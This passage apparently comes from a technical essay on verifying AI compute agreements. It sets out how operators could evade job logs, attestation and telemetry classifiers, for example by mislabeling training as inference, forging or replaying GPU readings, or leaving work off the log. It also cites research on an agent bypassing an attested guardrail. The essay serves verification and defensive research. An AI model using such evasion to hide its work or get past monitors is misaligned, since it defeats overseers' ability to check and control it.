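| Field | Recorded value | Who could have made it false | Could the logger notice? |
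|---|---|---|---|
| User | svc-chat | An administrator using that login | No, because the login is valid |
| Job name | inference-serving | The user, or the writer of a submission plugin | Only if it contradicts another field |
| Comment | Production chat traffic | The user, or the writer of a submission plugin | Only if it contradicts another field |
| Account | products | The user, or the administrators who assign accounts | It could detect an unassigned account, but not a wrong choice among assigned ones |
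| WCKey | inference-serving | The user, or the administrators who assign keys | It could detect an unassigned key, but not a wrong choice among assigned ones |
| Job number | 90417 | Nobody, as long as the approved scheduler runs unaltered | No check needed |
| Start and end | October 1, 00:00, to October 31, 00:00 | Administrators who control the clock | Partly, by comparing the times with nonces from the verifier |
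| Machines | 512 | Administrators who decide which hardware is behind each machine name | Only if every machine attests its identity |
| GPUs | 4,096 | Administrators who write the configuration | Only if the machines attest what they contain |
| Average GPU utilization | 70% | Administrators who control the node agents | Only if the value is impossible |
| Energy | 10.6 trillion joules | Administrators who control the node agents or sensors | Only if the value is impossible |
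| Exit code | 0 (success) | The writer of the job's script | No |

The recorded energy corresponds to an average of 8 kilowatts per eight-GPU machine. If such a machine can draw at most 10 kilowatts, the job can use at most about 13.3 trillion joules. The recorded value passes this check, but a false value of 8 trillion joules would also pass.

The record doesn't contain the number of arithmetic operations, which is what many proposed limits on training refer to. The verifier has to estimate it:

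4,096 GPUs × 720 hours ≈ 2.95 million GPU-hours

2.95 million × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations

The rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per GPU is an assumption. If the GPUs were idle half the time, the total number of operations would be half as large. The GPU-hours would stay the same, because Slurm counts the time a job holds the machines, whether or not it uses them.

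As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations are enough to train a model with 70 billion weights on about 10 trillion tokens. Forward passes alone take two operations per weight per token, so the same total would let that model process about 30 trillion tokens. Generating text is usually slower than this because the GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. But the number of GPUs and the duration are consistent with either use, so the operator could present the training run as a chat service by changing only the text fields.

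### Several kinds of work in one job

Even a user who wants to label a job correctly may find that no single label fits, because Slurm assigns machines to a job and the user's program can then start any number of other programs on them. In the trial on LUMI, Jakobsche and colleagues recorded 2,317,859 processes in 13,448 jobs, an average of about 172 per job. The real number was higher, because when a job ran many copies of a program in parallel, the tool collected data from only one. A single job record can therefore cover many processes. Most of these were probably small helper programs, though, so the count does not show that the jobs mixed different kinds of work.

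Slurm can record parts of a job separately, as job steps, if the user starts them through Slurm. A program that starts its own processes creates no new steps, so an AI team can hold 4,096 GPUs for a month and run its own queue of tasks on them without Slurm recording those tasks.

Suppose the job in the table did serve customers for its first 12 days, but the team then shut down the service and used the same GPUs for training during the remaining 18 days. The label was true when the user typed it. The training used about 1.77 million GPU-hours, or roughly 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations at the assumed rate, yet the record is identical to that of a job that served customers all month. Unlike work that bypasses the scheduler, this training is fully included in the log's GPU-hours.

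Methods that identify a job's software can also miss the change. The method in *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* counts the processes that ran under each program name and picks the most frequent name not on an ignore list. If a job ran thousands of short serving processes and a few long training processes, this method would classify it as serving.

A verifier could reduce the problem by limiting how long a job may run or by requiring a new record whenever the type of work changes. A one-day limit would split the 30-day job into 30 records, each with its own label. The operator could still mix tasks within a day, and it would have to save and reload its work at each break. Requiring a new record for each change works only if the operator reports changes honestly.

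### True labels that mislead

An accurate label can also mislead. Reinforcement learning is the clearest example, because its rollouts can be correctly labeled "inference" even though they are part of training. Generating a token takes two operations per weight and training on it takes six, so rollouts account for a quarter of the operations if the model trains on every token it produces.

Generation can take a much larger share of GPU time than of computation. If the GPUs work at one-tenth of their training speed while generating text, generation takes 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 units of time per token, compared with 6 for training. That is 20/26, or about 77%, of the GPU time. If the operator divided the 4,096 GPUs accordingly, about 3,150 would generate text and about 950 would update the weights. The exact split depends on the model and the hardware, but generation can easily take more than half.

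An operator could run the two parts as separate jobs. The larger job would only run inference, so the label "inference" would be accurate. A verifier that added up the labels would find that 77% of the GPU time went to inference, although all of it was for a training run. The label "inference-serving" would be false if "serving" meant answering customers, but Slurm doesn't define the word, so the operator could argue that the job was serving text to its own training program.

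A similar problem arises when a company uses one model to write training data for another. The first job only runs forward passes. A second job then trains the other model on that data, perhaps months later and in another data center. Whether or not an agreement permits this, the first job's record has no field that connects it to the second.

Dean and Larsen's separate column for inference that feeds into training would show such cases if operators filled it in truthfully. In Slurm, that column would be another text field that the user fills in.

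## Which claims the log alone can support

An operator can falsify a job record in too many ways for a verifier to check them one at a time, so the verifier needs a rule for deciding whether a conclusion follows from a signed log, whatever the operator has done to the inputs.

### A test for claims

Let w stand for what really happened in the data center, including which machines ran and what they computed. Let a stand for the operator's choices about what to report: the labels, the settings and the programs on the machines that send in figures. The logger receives an input x, which depends on both, and turns it into the log y:

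x = g(w, a)

y = f(x)

Here f is the approved logging software, and g is everything between the events and the logger. Remote attestation establishes f, because the verifier has reviewed the code and knows that the machine loaded it. It does not establish g, which depends on people and machines that the operator controls.

The log supports a claim only if the claim is true in every situation in which the operator could have produced that log. One counterexample is enough to show that the log does not support the claim.

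The log lists job 48213, which ran for six days on 512 GPUs, as "inference". The user could have typed that label whether the GPUs were answering users' questions or training a model. The machines could also have sent the same resource figures in both cases, so the logger would have received the same input and written the same entry. Since the entry could be the same whether or not the work was inference, the log does not support the claim that it was.

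The argument holds for any f, so a logger with better code or stronger attestation would still receive identical inputs in the two situations and could not distinguish them. The verifier can learn more only by restricting the operator's choices or by getting information from another source.

Safeguards such as measured plugins and checks for impossible readings reduce the number of ways to produce the same log when a claim is false. But the log alone can't support the claim if even one way remains, and someone can usually still type a false label.

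One could object that this standard is too strict, since courts and auditors act on evidence that falls short of proof. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a job hides training. An operator that ran inference would certainly label it "inference". An operator that hid training would do the same, except that in 5% of cases a careless engineer leaves "pretrain" in the job name. By Bayes' rule, seeing the label "inference" lowers the chance of hidden training to

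(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 9.5%.

The label has barely changed the verifier's estimate, but it commits the operator to a statement that the verifier can test by other means.

### Earlier work on the same gap

The test does not come from a published source, but computer scientists have described the gap between f and g for more than twenty years. In *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004), Haldar, Chandra and Franz objected that attestation certifies which program file is running, when the remote party wants to know how the program will behave. They added that attestation conveys nothing about the properties of the program's input.

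One proposal is to run the program on a trusted virtual machine, a layer of software that can watch the program and attest to what it observes. A prototype watched a file-sharing program whose users could advertise files they did not have. Whenever a user advertised a file, the prototype checked that it existed on that user's machine. The checks added no measurable delay to 5,000 exchanges, which took about ten seconds either way.

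This replaces part of g with code that the verifier knows, and it works well when the machine can look up the fact. But as the example shows, a file with the right name can have the wrong contents. A similar watcher on a cluster could confirm that a program called "chat-server" exists and ran, even if that program was training a model.

Town Crier, a system that Zhang, Cecchetti and colleagues presented in 2016, supplies data from websites to smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that can pay out automatically, for instance when a flight is late. A smart contract cannot look up the flight itself, so Town Crier uses code running inside a TEE to fetch the information from a website and sign it. The signature gives the contract evidence that the website supplied this answer, but the answer could still be wrong.

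That is often enough for flight insurance, because the website's owner usually has no stake in the policy, but a scheduler gets its inputs from the party that would gain most from falsifying them.

### Nine claims

The table applies the test to nine claims. It assumes that f covers the scheduler, its settings and its plugins as well as the logger, that nobody has compromised this software, and that the logger signs records as the scheduler produces them.

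| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The approved build wrote the entry | Supported | Only that build can use the signing key |
| Nobody has altered the entry since | Supported | A change would break the signature |
| Someone submitted a job with this label under this credential | Supported | The approved scheduler received the label and checked the credential |
| The scheduler allocated these node names | Supported | Allocation is the scheduler's own action |
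| The names belonged to real GPUs | Not supported | The operator decides which hardware is behind each name |
| The GPUs were busy for the stated time | Not supported | The operator's machines report their own activity |
| The work was inference | Not supported | The operator can give training the same label and figures |
| Total compute was X | Not supported | The log lacks reliable figures for the hardware and its activity |
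| No large training run occurred | Not supported | Training could be mislabeled or missing from the log |

The log alone can support only claims about what the approved software did. The scheduler's record that it allocated "node017" is reliable because allocating a machine consists of the scheduler making that decision. Similarly, a court's register is excellent evidence of what the court decided, since the court both made and recorded the decision, but weaker evidence of what the defendant did.

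The credential in a log entry identifies a login but not the person who used it. For example, an administrator may have used the login while its owner was on holiday. A company investigating its own staff could use the entry as a lead, but a treaty verifier that suspects the whole company learns little from it.

The log can overstate or understate the hardware behind a node name. One computer could answer under 64 names, each registered as an eight-GPU machine, and report a steady load from 512 GPUs that are somewhere else. The log would then show legitimate work while those GPUs trained a model. A name registered with eight GPUs could also belong to a machine with sixteen, and the log would omit half of that machine's capacity.

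Even real GPUs may do much less work than their hours suggest. Baker and colleagues report that an AI chip's utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the way engineers have written the software. For the 30-day job with 2.95 million GPU-hours, and assuming a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second per GPU, this gives

at 1%: about 1.1 × 10²³ operations

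at 90%: about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

According to Gloria Z, the strict threshold in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty is 10²⁴ operations. The same number of GPU-hours can correspond to a total far below or well above that threshold.

If the verifier knew that there were 4,096 GPUs of a particular model, it could multiply their combined peak speed by the time to get an upper limit of 1.06 × 10²⁵ operations. This limit would hold whether the GPUs were busy or idle. The log alone does not support even this limit, because it does not establish what hardware the names in it referred to.

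The claim that no large training run occurred is the hardest to support, because it concerns everything the operator did. A small omission from the log can hide a run that makes the claim false. In a rough calculation by Gloria Z, a data center has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the operator diverts 1% of them, those 100 GPUs perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days.

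An operator could also combine two violations that are each below the threshold but together exceed it, for example by mislabeling 6 × 10²³ operations in the log and performing another 6 × 10²³ outside it. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as checking each category against half of the overall limit. They also point out that a rational violator chooses the check it is most likely to evade, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that the weakest check catches it. Better evidence about job labels would not help much if operators could easily leave work out of the log.

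### Attesting the senders

One objection is that attestation can extend beyond the logger. If an altered node agent can send false figures, the verifier can require an approved node agent and attest it too. The verifier can then do the same for whatever supplies the node agent's data, and so on, until the operator controls nothing that could falsify the figures.

The first step does bring real benefits. Let h be the approved node agent and z the data it receives. The logger's input is now h(z), and the log is

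y = f(h(z)), where z = g′(w, a).

The verifier knows both f and h. Because the operator can no longer edit the node agent, it has fewer choices, and g′ covers a shorter path than g did. The boundary between the attested and unattested parts has moved outward, from the logger's input to the node agent's input.

Gloria Z describes how each NVIDIA H100 GPU has a unique identity and its own attestation, which the program that starts the machine can collect. If the node agent includes these attestations in its reports, the verifier can connect a name such as "node017" to eight genuine GPUs.

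GPUs could also sign readings of their own activity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a meter on the chip, ideally inside a TEE, counts clock cycles or something similar, and the chip signs the result with its own private key. The verifier can then confirm that the readings came from that chip. The operator could still keep the chip busy with pointless calculations, which the paper lists as a way to disguise a workload.

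The operator's network still carries all these reports. Shi, Perrig and Van Doorn's *BIND*, a design for attesting the individual pieces of code that produce data, describes how an untrusted carrier can withhold a validly signed message, deliver an old one again or substitute one message for another. For example, an operator could present a report from a machine that served customers as the report of a machine that trained a model. Sequence numbers, timestamps and a signed note of each message's purpose can expose these tricks if the logger checks them.

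The node agent may also not see everything on its own machine. Gloria Z warns that if the agent runs in a protected virtual machine, the hypervisor (the software that creates virtual machines) could start a second one with a different model and no monitoring. Neither virtual machine could inspect the other, because TEEs are designed to prevent this. Attestation therefore has to cover the whole chip and the hypervisor, not just the node agent's virtual machine.

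All this has to work across the cluster. Birkholz and colleagues call a system a composite device if its trustworthiness depends on appraising every one of its parts. For the 30-day job, that would mean appraising 512 machines and 4,096 GPUs, with a new check whenever staff replaced a broken machine or GPU.

### Attesting the job itself

Even if the GPUs are genuine and the node agents are honest, a user can run a training program under the label "inference". The next step is to attest the program. Baker and colleagues describe workload certificates, in which a chip signs a statement about how it produced a result, for example that a particular text came from a particular model and input. If the verifier has reviewed a program and found it can only run forward passes, a certificate for that program is much better evidence of inference than a label.

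The objection is strongest for such a program, and there it succeeds, but the program is difficult to review. Baker and colleagues warn that malicious code or data can defeat a certificate. For example, a supposed training program could overwrite the weights with precomputed values hidden in its data and never perform a gradient update. The verifier could require training code to have separate functions for the forward pass, the gradient and the update, then replace the gradient function with its own and check whether the results agree.

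Even a program that only runs inference can be part of a training run. A chat server needs a way to load new weights when the company updates its model. A reinforcement learning run needs the same feature because it sends updated weights to the GPUs that generate text. The server's code may be identical in both cases, which differ in where the weights come from and where the text goes.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) observes that the hardware mechanisms in policy proposals have received little engineering scrutiny.

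The following table gives the verdicts on the five unsupported claims after each extension, assuming that the extension works as intended.

| Claim | Node agents and GPUs attested | Job programs also attested and reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| The names belonged to real GPUs | Supported | Supported |
| The GPUs were busy for the stated time | Supported if they sign their own activity readings | Supported if they sign their own activity readings |
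| The work was inference | Not supported | Supported for reviewed programs, if the agreement defines inference by the operations performed |
| Total compute was X | Supported only as an upper limit for the attested GPUs | Supported as a closer estimate for the attested GPUs |
| No large training run occurred | Not supported | Not supported |

### An attested guardrail

A valid proof about a program can fail to establish what people want to know. One example involves AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks on their own. Developers often advertise a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones, but users cannot see whether the guardrail runs. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets developers prove that it does.

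The developer puts an open-source guardrail in a TEE, which measures it, and then loads the private agent. For each response, the hardware signs the guardrail's measurement together with a hash of the user's message and the response. The user recalculates the hashes and compares them with the signed values. Jin and colleagues tried changing a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the attestation and the text of the response. The check caught all 210 attempts. Running in the TEE made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25–38% slower.

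The guardrails themselves did less well, with one content filter recognizing only 54% of the unsafe examples in its test. Even if the developer is honest, a response can still be harmful after this filter has provably run. A dishonest developer can also study the public code and look for ways around it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof while misleading its users, and warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

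They also discuss the agent, which the TEE does not measure because the agent arrives later. If a flaw in the measured program lets the agent run commands inside the TEE, the agent could bypass the guardrail. They suggest accepting only agents that consist of text instructions and contain no executable code. A cluster could not easily adopt that rule, since its purpose is to run users' code.

The user of a guarded agent has one advantage over the verifier of a job log. The user wrote the message, so they already know x (in the test's notation) and can check that the signed hash matches it. The verifier can also get a hash of x, but the operator supplied x, and the verifier has no original to compare it with.

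### Where the regress stops

Shi and colleagues' definition of genuine data explains why attesting more senders cannot solve the whole problem. They define data as genuine if a genuine program derived it from genuine inputs. Those inputs must meet the same definition, and tracing them back eventually leads to what they call primitive data, which enters the system from outside. Their examples are human input, configuration files and external timing. BIND can cover a whole chain of processing with a single signature, but it cannot guarantee that the primitive data was genuine.

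There are three possible ways to check a job label. A program can check that a label such as "inference" is one of the permitted words, and a trusted input path can confirm who typed it. Neither shows that the label is true. A trusted authority could certify that, but it would first have to find out what the job did, and a verifier with access to such an authority would hardly need the label.

For some claims, a declaration may be the only evidence available when the job runs. Suppose a company generates a billion words of text and stores them. The text could be for a customer or for training the next model, and the computation could be the same in either case. Even perfect attestation of the chips would then not show which use was intended.

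Attestation also cannot show that a sensor is measuring the right thing. A power meter can attest its software and sign its readings, which shows that it converted the current it sensed into a number by the approved rules. The operator could still attach a genuine meter to the wrong rack or run other equipment on the same line. An inspector who traced the cable might discover this, but attesting the meter's software again would not.

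Finally, the log alone cannot support claims about machines that send no attestation. O'Gara and colleagues note that an operator can report selectively if the verifier does not know which devices made up a cluster. They also describe how a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between supposedly separate clusters, so that several small clusters train one large model.

Baker and colleagues suggest that secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software, might prevent chips from skipping their certificates. But this would apply only to chips with adequate security features, and they estimate that replacing the others would cost $120 billion (4 million GPUs at $30,000 each). Until secure boot covers every chip, an operator can obtain valid signatures from every attested machine in a building and train a model on unattested machines next to them.

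## Certified recorders that were given false inputs

Outside AI, people have made trusted recording devices produce false records by tampering with their inputs. The best-documented case involves lorry drivers in the European Union, whose recorders have much the same protection as an attested job log.

### The tachograph

A tachograph is a recorder in the cab of a lorry or coach that logs when the vehicle moves and what the driver is doing. EU law limits driving hours and sets minimum rest periods, partly because tired drivers cause accidents. Companies have a strong motive to break these rules, because overworking drivers lets them undercut competitors. Staff costs make up 30–40% of a transport company's operating costs, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011). About six million vehicles had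 a tachograph at the end of 2010, and vehicles registered since May 2006 have had to carry a digital one.

A digital tachograph consists of a recording unit in the cab, a motion sensor at the gearbox and a cable between them. Each driver inserts a personal smart card. The current law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014), requires a certification body to approve the security of the equipment. Approved workshops seal the equipment, including the connection between sensor and gearbox, and inspect it at least every two years. Downloaded data comes with a digital signature.

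### What the driver selects and what the sensor supplies

The unit sorts a driver's time into four activities. *Construction and functional requirements for recording equipment*, part of the technical rules for newer tachographs, explains how the unit records each one. The unit treats the vehicle as moving once the sensor has sent more than one pulse per second for at least five seconds. It then records "driving", whatever the driver has selected. When the vehicle stops, the unit switches to "work", and the driver can select another activity manually.

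| Activity | How it enters the record | Evidence besides the driver's word |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Automatically | Pulses from the motion sensor |
| Other work, such as unloading | Automatically when the vehicle stops, or by hand | The vehicle is stationary |
| Availability, such as being on call | By hand for the driver | The vehicle is stationary |
| Break or rest | By hand | The vehicle is stationary |

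*Construction and functional requirements for recording equipment* also lets drivers account for time away from the vehicle. When they insert their card, they can enter what they did since they last took it out, but they cannot enter "driving".

A driver who unloads for an hour with the unit set to "rest" creates a false entry with a valid signature. This takes no more skill than falsely entering "inference" on a job form. Hiding an hour of driving is harder, because the driver has to make the sensor give a false reading.

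### False readings with valid signatures

A 2009 European Commission directive describes how people began installing devices to cheat the digital tachograph after it was introduced. In 2010 the British trade magazine Commercial Motor reported that drivers were using magnets to disrupt the signal and hide hours they had driven.

Suppose a lorry travels for ten hours at 80 kilometers per hour, and for the last three hours a magnet keeps the sensor from detecting movement. The unit records seven hours of driving and 560 kilometers, and the signature on this false record is valid. If the driver has selected "rest", the unit also records the last three hours as rest, although the lorry covers 240 kilometers in that time.

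Authenticating the sensor's messages does not prevent tampering with a magnet. According to *Construction and functional requirements for recording equipment*, the unit raises an alarm if a message from the sensor fails authentication, but a magnet affects the sensor before it creates the message. Attested node agents on a cluster have the same weakness.

Official figures on how common the problem is are old and rough. The European Commission counted about 300,000 offences involving recording equipment in nine million roadside checks in 2007–2008, or roughly 3%. That total includes both manipulated equipment and simpler offences, such as driving without a card or using a colleague's. Two European enforcement networks report that officers in the United Kingdom found fraud or manipulation in 10–20% of their checks.

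Neither figure gives the rate among all lorries. Officers can pick out suspicious-looking vehicles to check, which raises the figures, and they miss some manipulation, which lowers them. But the figures do show that certification and signatures had not stopped the cheating.

### A second source of motion data

*Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* (2009) introduced the first major fix, after the European Commission's research center had reported on attacks against the tachograph. It made one known attack harder by requiring that, from October 2012, new motion sensors either be immune to magnetic fields or respond to them in a way that made the unit record a fault.

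The regulation also guarded against unforeseen attacks by requiring the unit to compare the motion sensor with at least one independent source of information about the vehicle's movement. If the sensor reported zero speed while the other source reported movement for more than a minute, the unit had to record a "vehicle motion conflict". In the example, the three hours of supposed rest would have produced such an event. The unit stores the start and end times of the longest conflicts and the numbers of the cards inserted at the time, so an officer can identify the probable driver.

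The mandatory alarm covered only a reported speed of zero, so a sensor that reported half the true speed might not have triggered it. This would not have hidden any driving time, however, because the unit records "driving" at any speed. The rules also let companies keep older tachographs that still worked, so lorries without the second source stayed in use.

Newer tachographs use satellite navigation as their second source. They also store the vehicle's position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving. If the lorry in the example had followed a fairly straight route, an officer could see that it had ended the day much more than 560 kilometers from where it started.

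The unit does not record a motion conflict while a ferry or train is carrying the lorry with its wheels still, or while the lorry is being used outside the scope of the rules. According to *Construction and functional requirements for recording equipment*, the driver enters both conditions by hand, so a false entry can switch off the check for false data. An officer can still expose a driver who claims to have been on a ferry when the lorry was far from any ferry route. An AI agreement that exempted GPUs from monitoring during "maintenance" would have the same weakness, and the verifier would need some evidence that the maintenance was real.

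The second source can also be attacked. In 2021 the EU required the next version of the tachograph to use authenticated signals from Galileo, its satellite navigation system. But the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/980* (2023) provided for a transitional tachograph because the authentication service was still in public testing. Cryptography is useful here because neither the driver nor the company runs the system that sends the signals. Signing the motion sensor's data doesn't give the same protection, because the driver has access to the sensor.

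### Roadside checks

A motion conflict may have an innocent cause. EU law defines an event as an abnormal operation that "may result from a fraud attempt", and people have to find out whether it did. Officers with the right equipment can query newer tachographs wirelessly as lorries drive past. The reply includes data on motion conflicts, sensor faults, power interruptions and attempted security breaches. The EU regulation forbids automatic fines based on this reply, but officers can use it to decide which lorries to stop.

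If officers then have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, they can send the lorry to an approved workshop, which tests the tachograph and looks for manipulation devices. Officers may also stop lorries at random, so a driver may be inspected even after a clean wireless reply. The European Commission's 2009 directive added dedicated checks for fraudulent devices at the roadside and at company premises.

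Workshops also need oversight because they set up and seal the equipment. The European Commission listed fraudulent or negligent workshops among the system's weaknesses. Current law requires authorities to conduct unannounced technical audits of at least 10% of workshops each year and to prevent conflicts of interest between workshops and transport companies. The people who configure a cluster's machines usually work for its operator, which is the arrangement the tachograph rules try to avoid.

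The main repairs therefore left the record's signature unchanged and added evidence that the driver could not easily control. It is less clear how much they reduced cheating. In 2011 the European Commission wrote that the 2009 changes had considerably reduced the tachograph's vulnerability to physical manipulation, but the rules on magnets and motion conflicts had not yet taken effect. The Commission also acknowledged that it had no historical data on fraud. The case for the second source rests mainly on the reasoning that a cheater now has to falsify two instruments consistently.

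A treaty verifier would also have less power than these officers, who can stop any lorry on a public road. Its inspectors could enter a data center only if the agreement gave them that right and the host government respected it.

### A camera that signed a picture it had not taken

In August 2025 Nikon added a signing service to its Z6III camera, mainly for media organizations and others whose work depends on trust. The camera attached a signed record of origin to each photo, in a format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Readers could check that a news picture came from a real camera.

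Within about a week, a user named Adam Horshack had found a way around it. The camera's multiple-exposure mode combines several shots into one picture and lets the photographer choose an existing file as the first. Z System User's *Nikon Z System News and Commentary* explains that the camera did not check whether this file was authentic before signing the combined picture as a photo it had taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Horshack later used the flaw to get a valid signature for an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airplane.

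Nikon suspended the service and acknowledged the problem in a notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). New users could no longer install certificates, but PetaPixel found that cameras that already had one could keep signing as long as their owners did not connect them to Nikon's online service. Nikon then revoked every certificate it had issued since the launch, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, so honest photographers also lost their proof of origin.

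Even then, some other verification websites accepted the faked images, heise online's *Photo news* reported. Revoking a certificate works only if whoever checks the signature also checks whether the certificate is still valid. If a verifier revoked a compromised logger's key, every organization that relied on the log would likewise have to check whether the key was still valid.

By suspending the service and revoking the certificates, Nikon told people to stop relying on the signature, but it added no independent evidence about any picture. A software fix could close this gap by making the camera refuse any first shot that it had not taken and signed itself. A scheduler cannot apply a similar rule to job labels, because every label comes from outside the scheduler.

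Even with the fix, a signed picture might not show a real event. If someone photographs a screen that displays an AI-generated image, a camera that works correctly will sign the result, and the signature will be valid because the camera did take the photo. To find out whether the event happened, an editor would need other evidence, such as pictures by other photographers who were there.

### Cotton in the air monitors

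In Xi'an, China, officials interfered with the air before it reached the sensors. When an automated monitoring station moved to a university rooftop in February 2016, an official kept a key and memorized the password to its monitors. According to a court case summary published by InforMEA, an environmental law database, two officials repeatedly entered the station between March and June and stuffed its samplers with cotton yarn. Sixth Tone reported that the yarn produced abnormally low pollution readings.

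A signature on the readings would not have helped, because the instruments were measuring whatever air got through the cotton. The national environmental authority noticed the "abnormal" values, and police then investigated, NDTV reported in 2016. A court later sentenced seven people, including two heads of district environmental protection branches, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV.

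The officials exposed their tampering by distorting the readings so much. If they had blocked less of the air, the readings might have looked like those of an ordinary clean day. An operator that knows which power readings are normal for inference could avoid this mistake by keeping its false readings within that range.

### Speed is easier to check than training

The tachograph's second source works because speed is a physical quantity that a gearbox sensor and a satellite receiver can measure in different ways. If they disagree, at least one is wrong. "Training", by contrast, is a classification of a computation. An independent sensor on a GPU can confirm how much power it drew, but both training and inference draw power.

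Tachographs have the same limitation once a lorry has stopped. The satellite receiver can confirm that the lorry stood in a warehouse yard from two until three o'clock, but not whether the driver was asleep or unloading. By law, the driver still chooses whether to record that time as "rest" or "work", and officers may check the entry against other documents. A delivery receipt signed at half past two, for example, could contradict an entry of "rest". To test the label "inference" in the same way, a verifier would need to find a measurable effect that training has on a machine and inference does not.

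## Checking the label against physical readings

The backward passes and weight updates of training both affect the current that a GPU draws. The weight update is especially distinctive because the GPU is mostly moving numbers in and out of memory, so the current dips briefly during each update. Detecting this pattern with an instrument could be evidence that a job labeled "inference" is actually training.

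The total energy a job uses is less informative. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that an operator can avoid the energy use of the backward pass only by training less. However, a power meter does not show how many tokens a GPU processed, and a chat service that handles three times as many tokens as a training job could use about as much energy. They also ran 286 configurations of work other than training on an H100, and in 101 of them the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was in the range typical of training. A verifier therefore needs to see how readings change over time, and also needs to know who took them.

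### Counters that the operator's software reports

NVIDIA GPUs record their own activity, and a software library called NVML reads out the figures. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these figures once per second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the computer. Collecting the readings does not slow the GPU down, and it gives the verifier no access to a model's weights or training data, which matters to companies that want to keep them secret.

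Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data center GPU. 867 runs were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. They tried to disguise the training in 421 of the training runs. They then fitted a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of several hundred decision trees. On runs held back from the fitting, it correctly decided whether a GPU was training 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the non-training work. Five seconds of readings worked almost as well as thirty. When they fitted the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99% accurate.

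The researchers tested the disguises in five rounds, each time devising new ways to fool the current classifier and then retraining it on examples of them. The 20 families of disguise use methods such as varying how hard the GPU works, reducing memory use, imitating other programs and mixing training with inference. Several fooled the original classifier almost every time. After retraining, the classifier recognized every disguise it had seen examples of.

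A treaty verifier would care more about disguises it has never seen, since a dishonest operator will not supply samples. Rahman and Tajdari tested this by fitting the classifier with one family of disguises left out at a time. It caught an average of 92.2% of the disguises left out. It did worst, at 43–87%, when the attacker had studied the inner workings of an earlier version. They call this a disaster scenario and compare it to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. It may be more likely than that comparison suggests, because they have released their classifier, and a state could build a close copy of a secret one by running the same kinds of work on its own GPUs.

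All these results depend on the assumption that the operator cannot forge the readings. On an ordinary server the operator can forge them, because its administrators control the software that reads the counters. They could replace this software with a program that makes up figures typical of a chat service, or record the readings from a real chat service and replay them during a later training run. The classifier would then correctly identify inference in readings that had nothing to do with the job. In the notation used earlier for the logger's input, the readings are another part of x.

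Rahman and Tajdari say that deployment would need three safeguards:

- The counters must reach the monitoring program by a path that the operator cannot tamper with, for example through protected firmware on the GPU.
- The hardware must sign the readings and tie them to a nonce, so that the operator can't substitute readings from a permitted job or replay old ones.
- The machine must attest the monitoring software, including the classifier, so that the operator can't install a version that calls everything inference.

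Existing attestation methods could provide much of the last safeguard, but the protected path is harder to provide. NVIDIA's GPUs can already sign an attestation report. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of these GPUs, describes the report as containing measurements and data that identify the firmware and driver. A GPU can therefore prove that its firmware is genuine while the operator's software misreports the GPU's power draw. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), tamper-resistant read paths and attested monitoring firmware do not yet exist.

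A GPU's power counter can be accurate and still miss part of a disguise. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug at the wall. During ordinary work the two rose together almost watt for watt, which suggests that the counter was accurate, and the rest of the computer used about 68–80 watts. Some disguises kept the main processor so busy that this figure rose to 180–230 watts. The GPU's counters could not register the extra power, but the plug did, which made the deception harder.

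### Timing a task on an untrusted GPU

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, assume that the operator may have tampered with both the GPU and the computer around it. They report that even an H100 keeps no sealed record of its use, and that the computer it sits in can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters. Their verifier therefore ignores the counters and instead sends the GPU a task containing fresh random numbers and times the reply. The task is easy to check but takes a predictable amount of work, so if the GPU is busy with something else, the answer should arrive late.

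Three of the tasks used by Monfared and colleagues put load on the GPU's processing units: a search puzzle like those used in cryptocurrencies, a long calculation whose steps must run in order, and a multiplication of large matrices, which is the main operation in AI. They ran these tasks alongside language models on two types of GPU. The models delayed the tasks' answers, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

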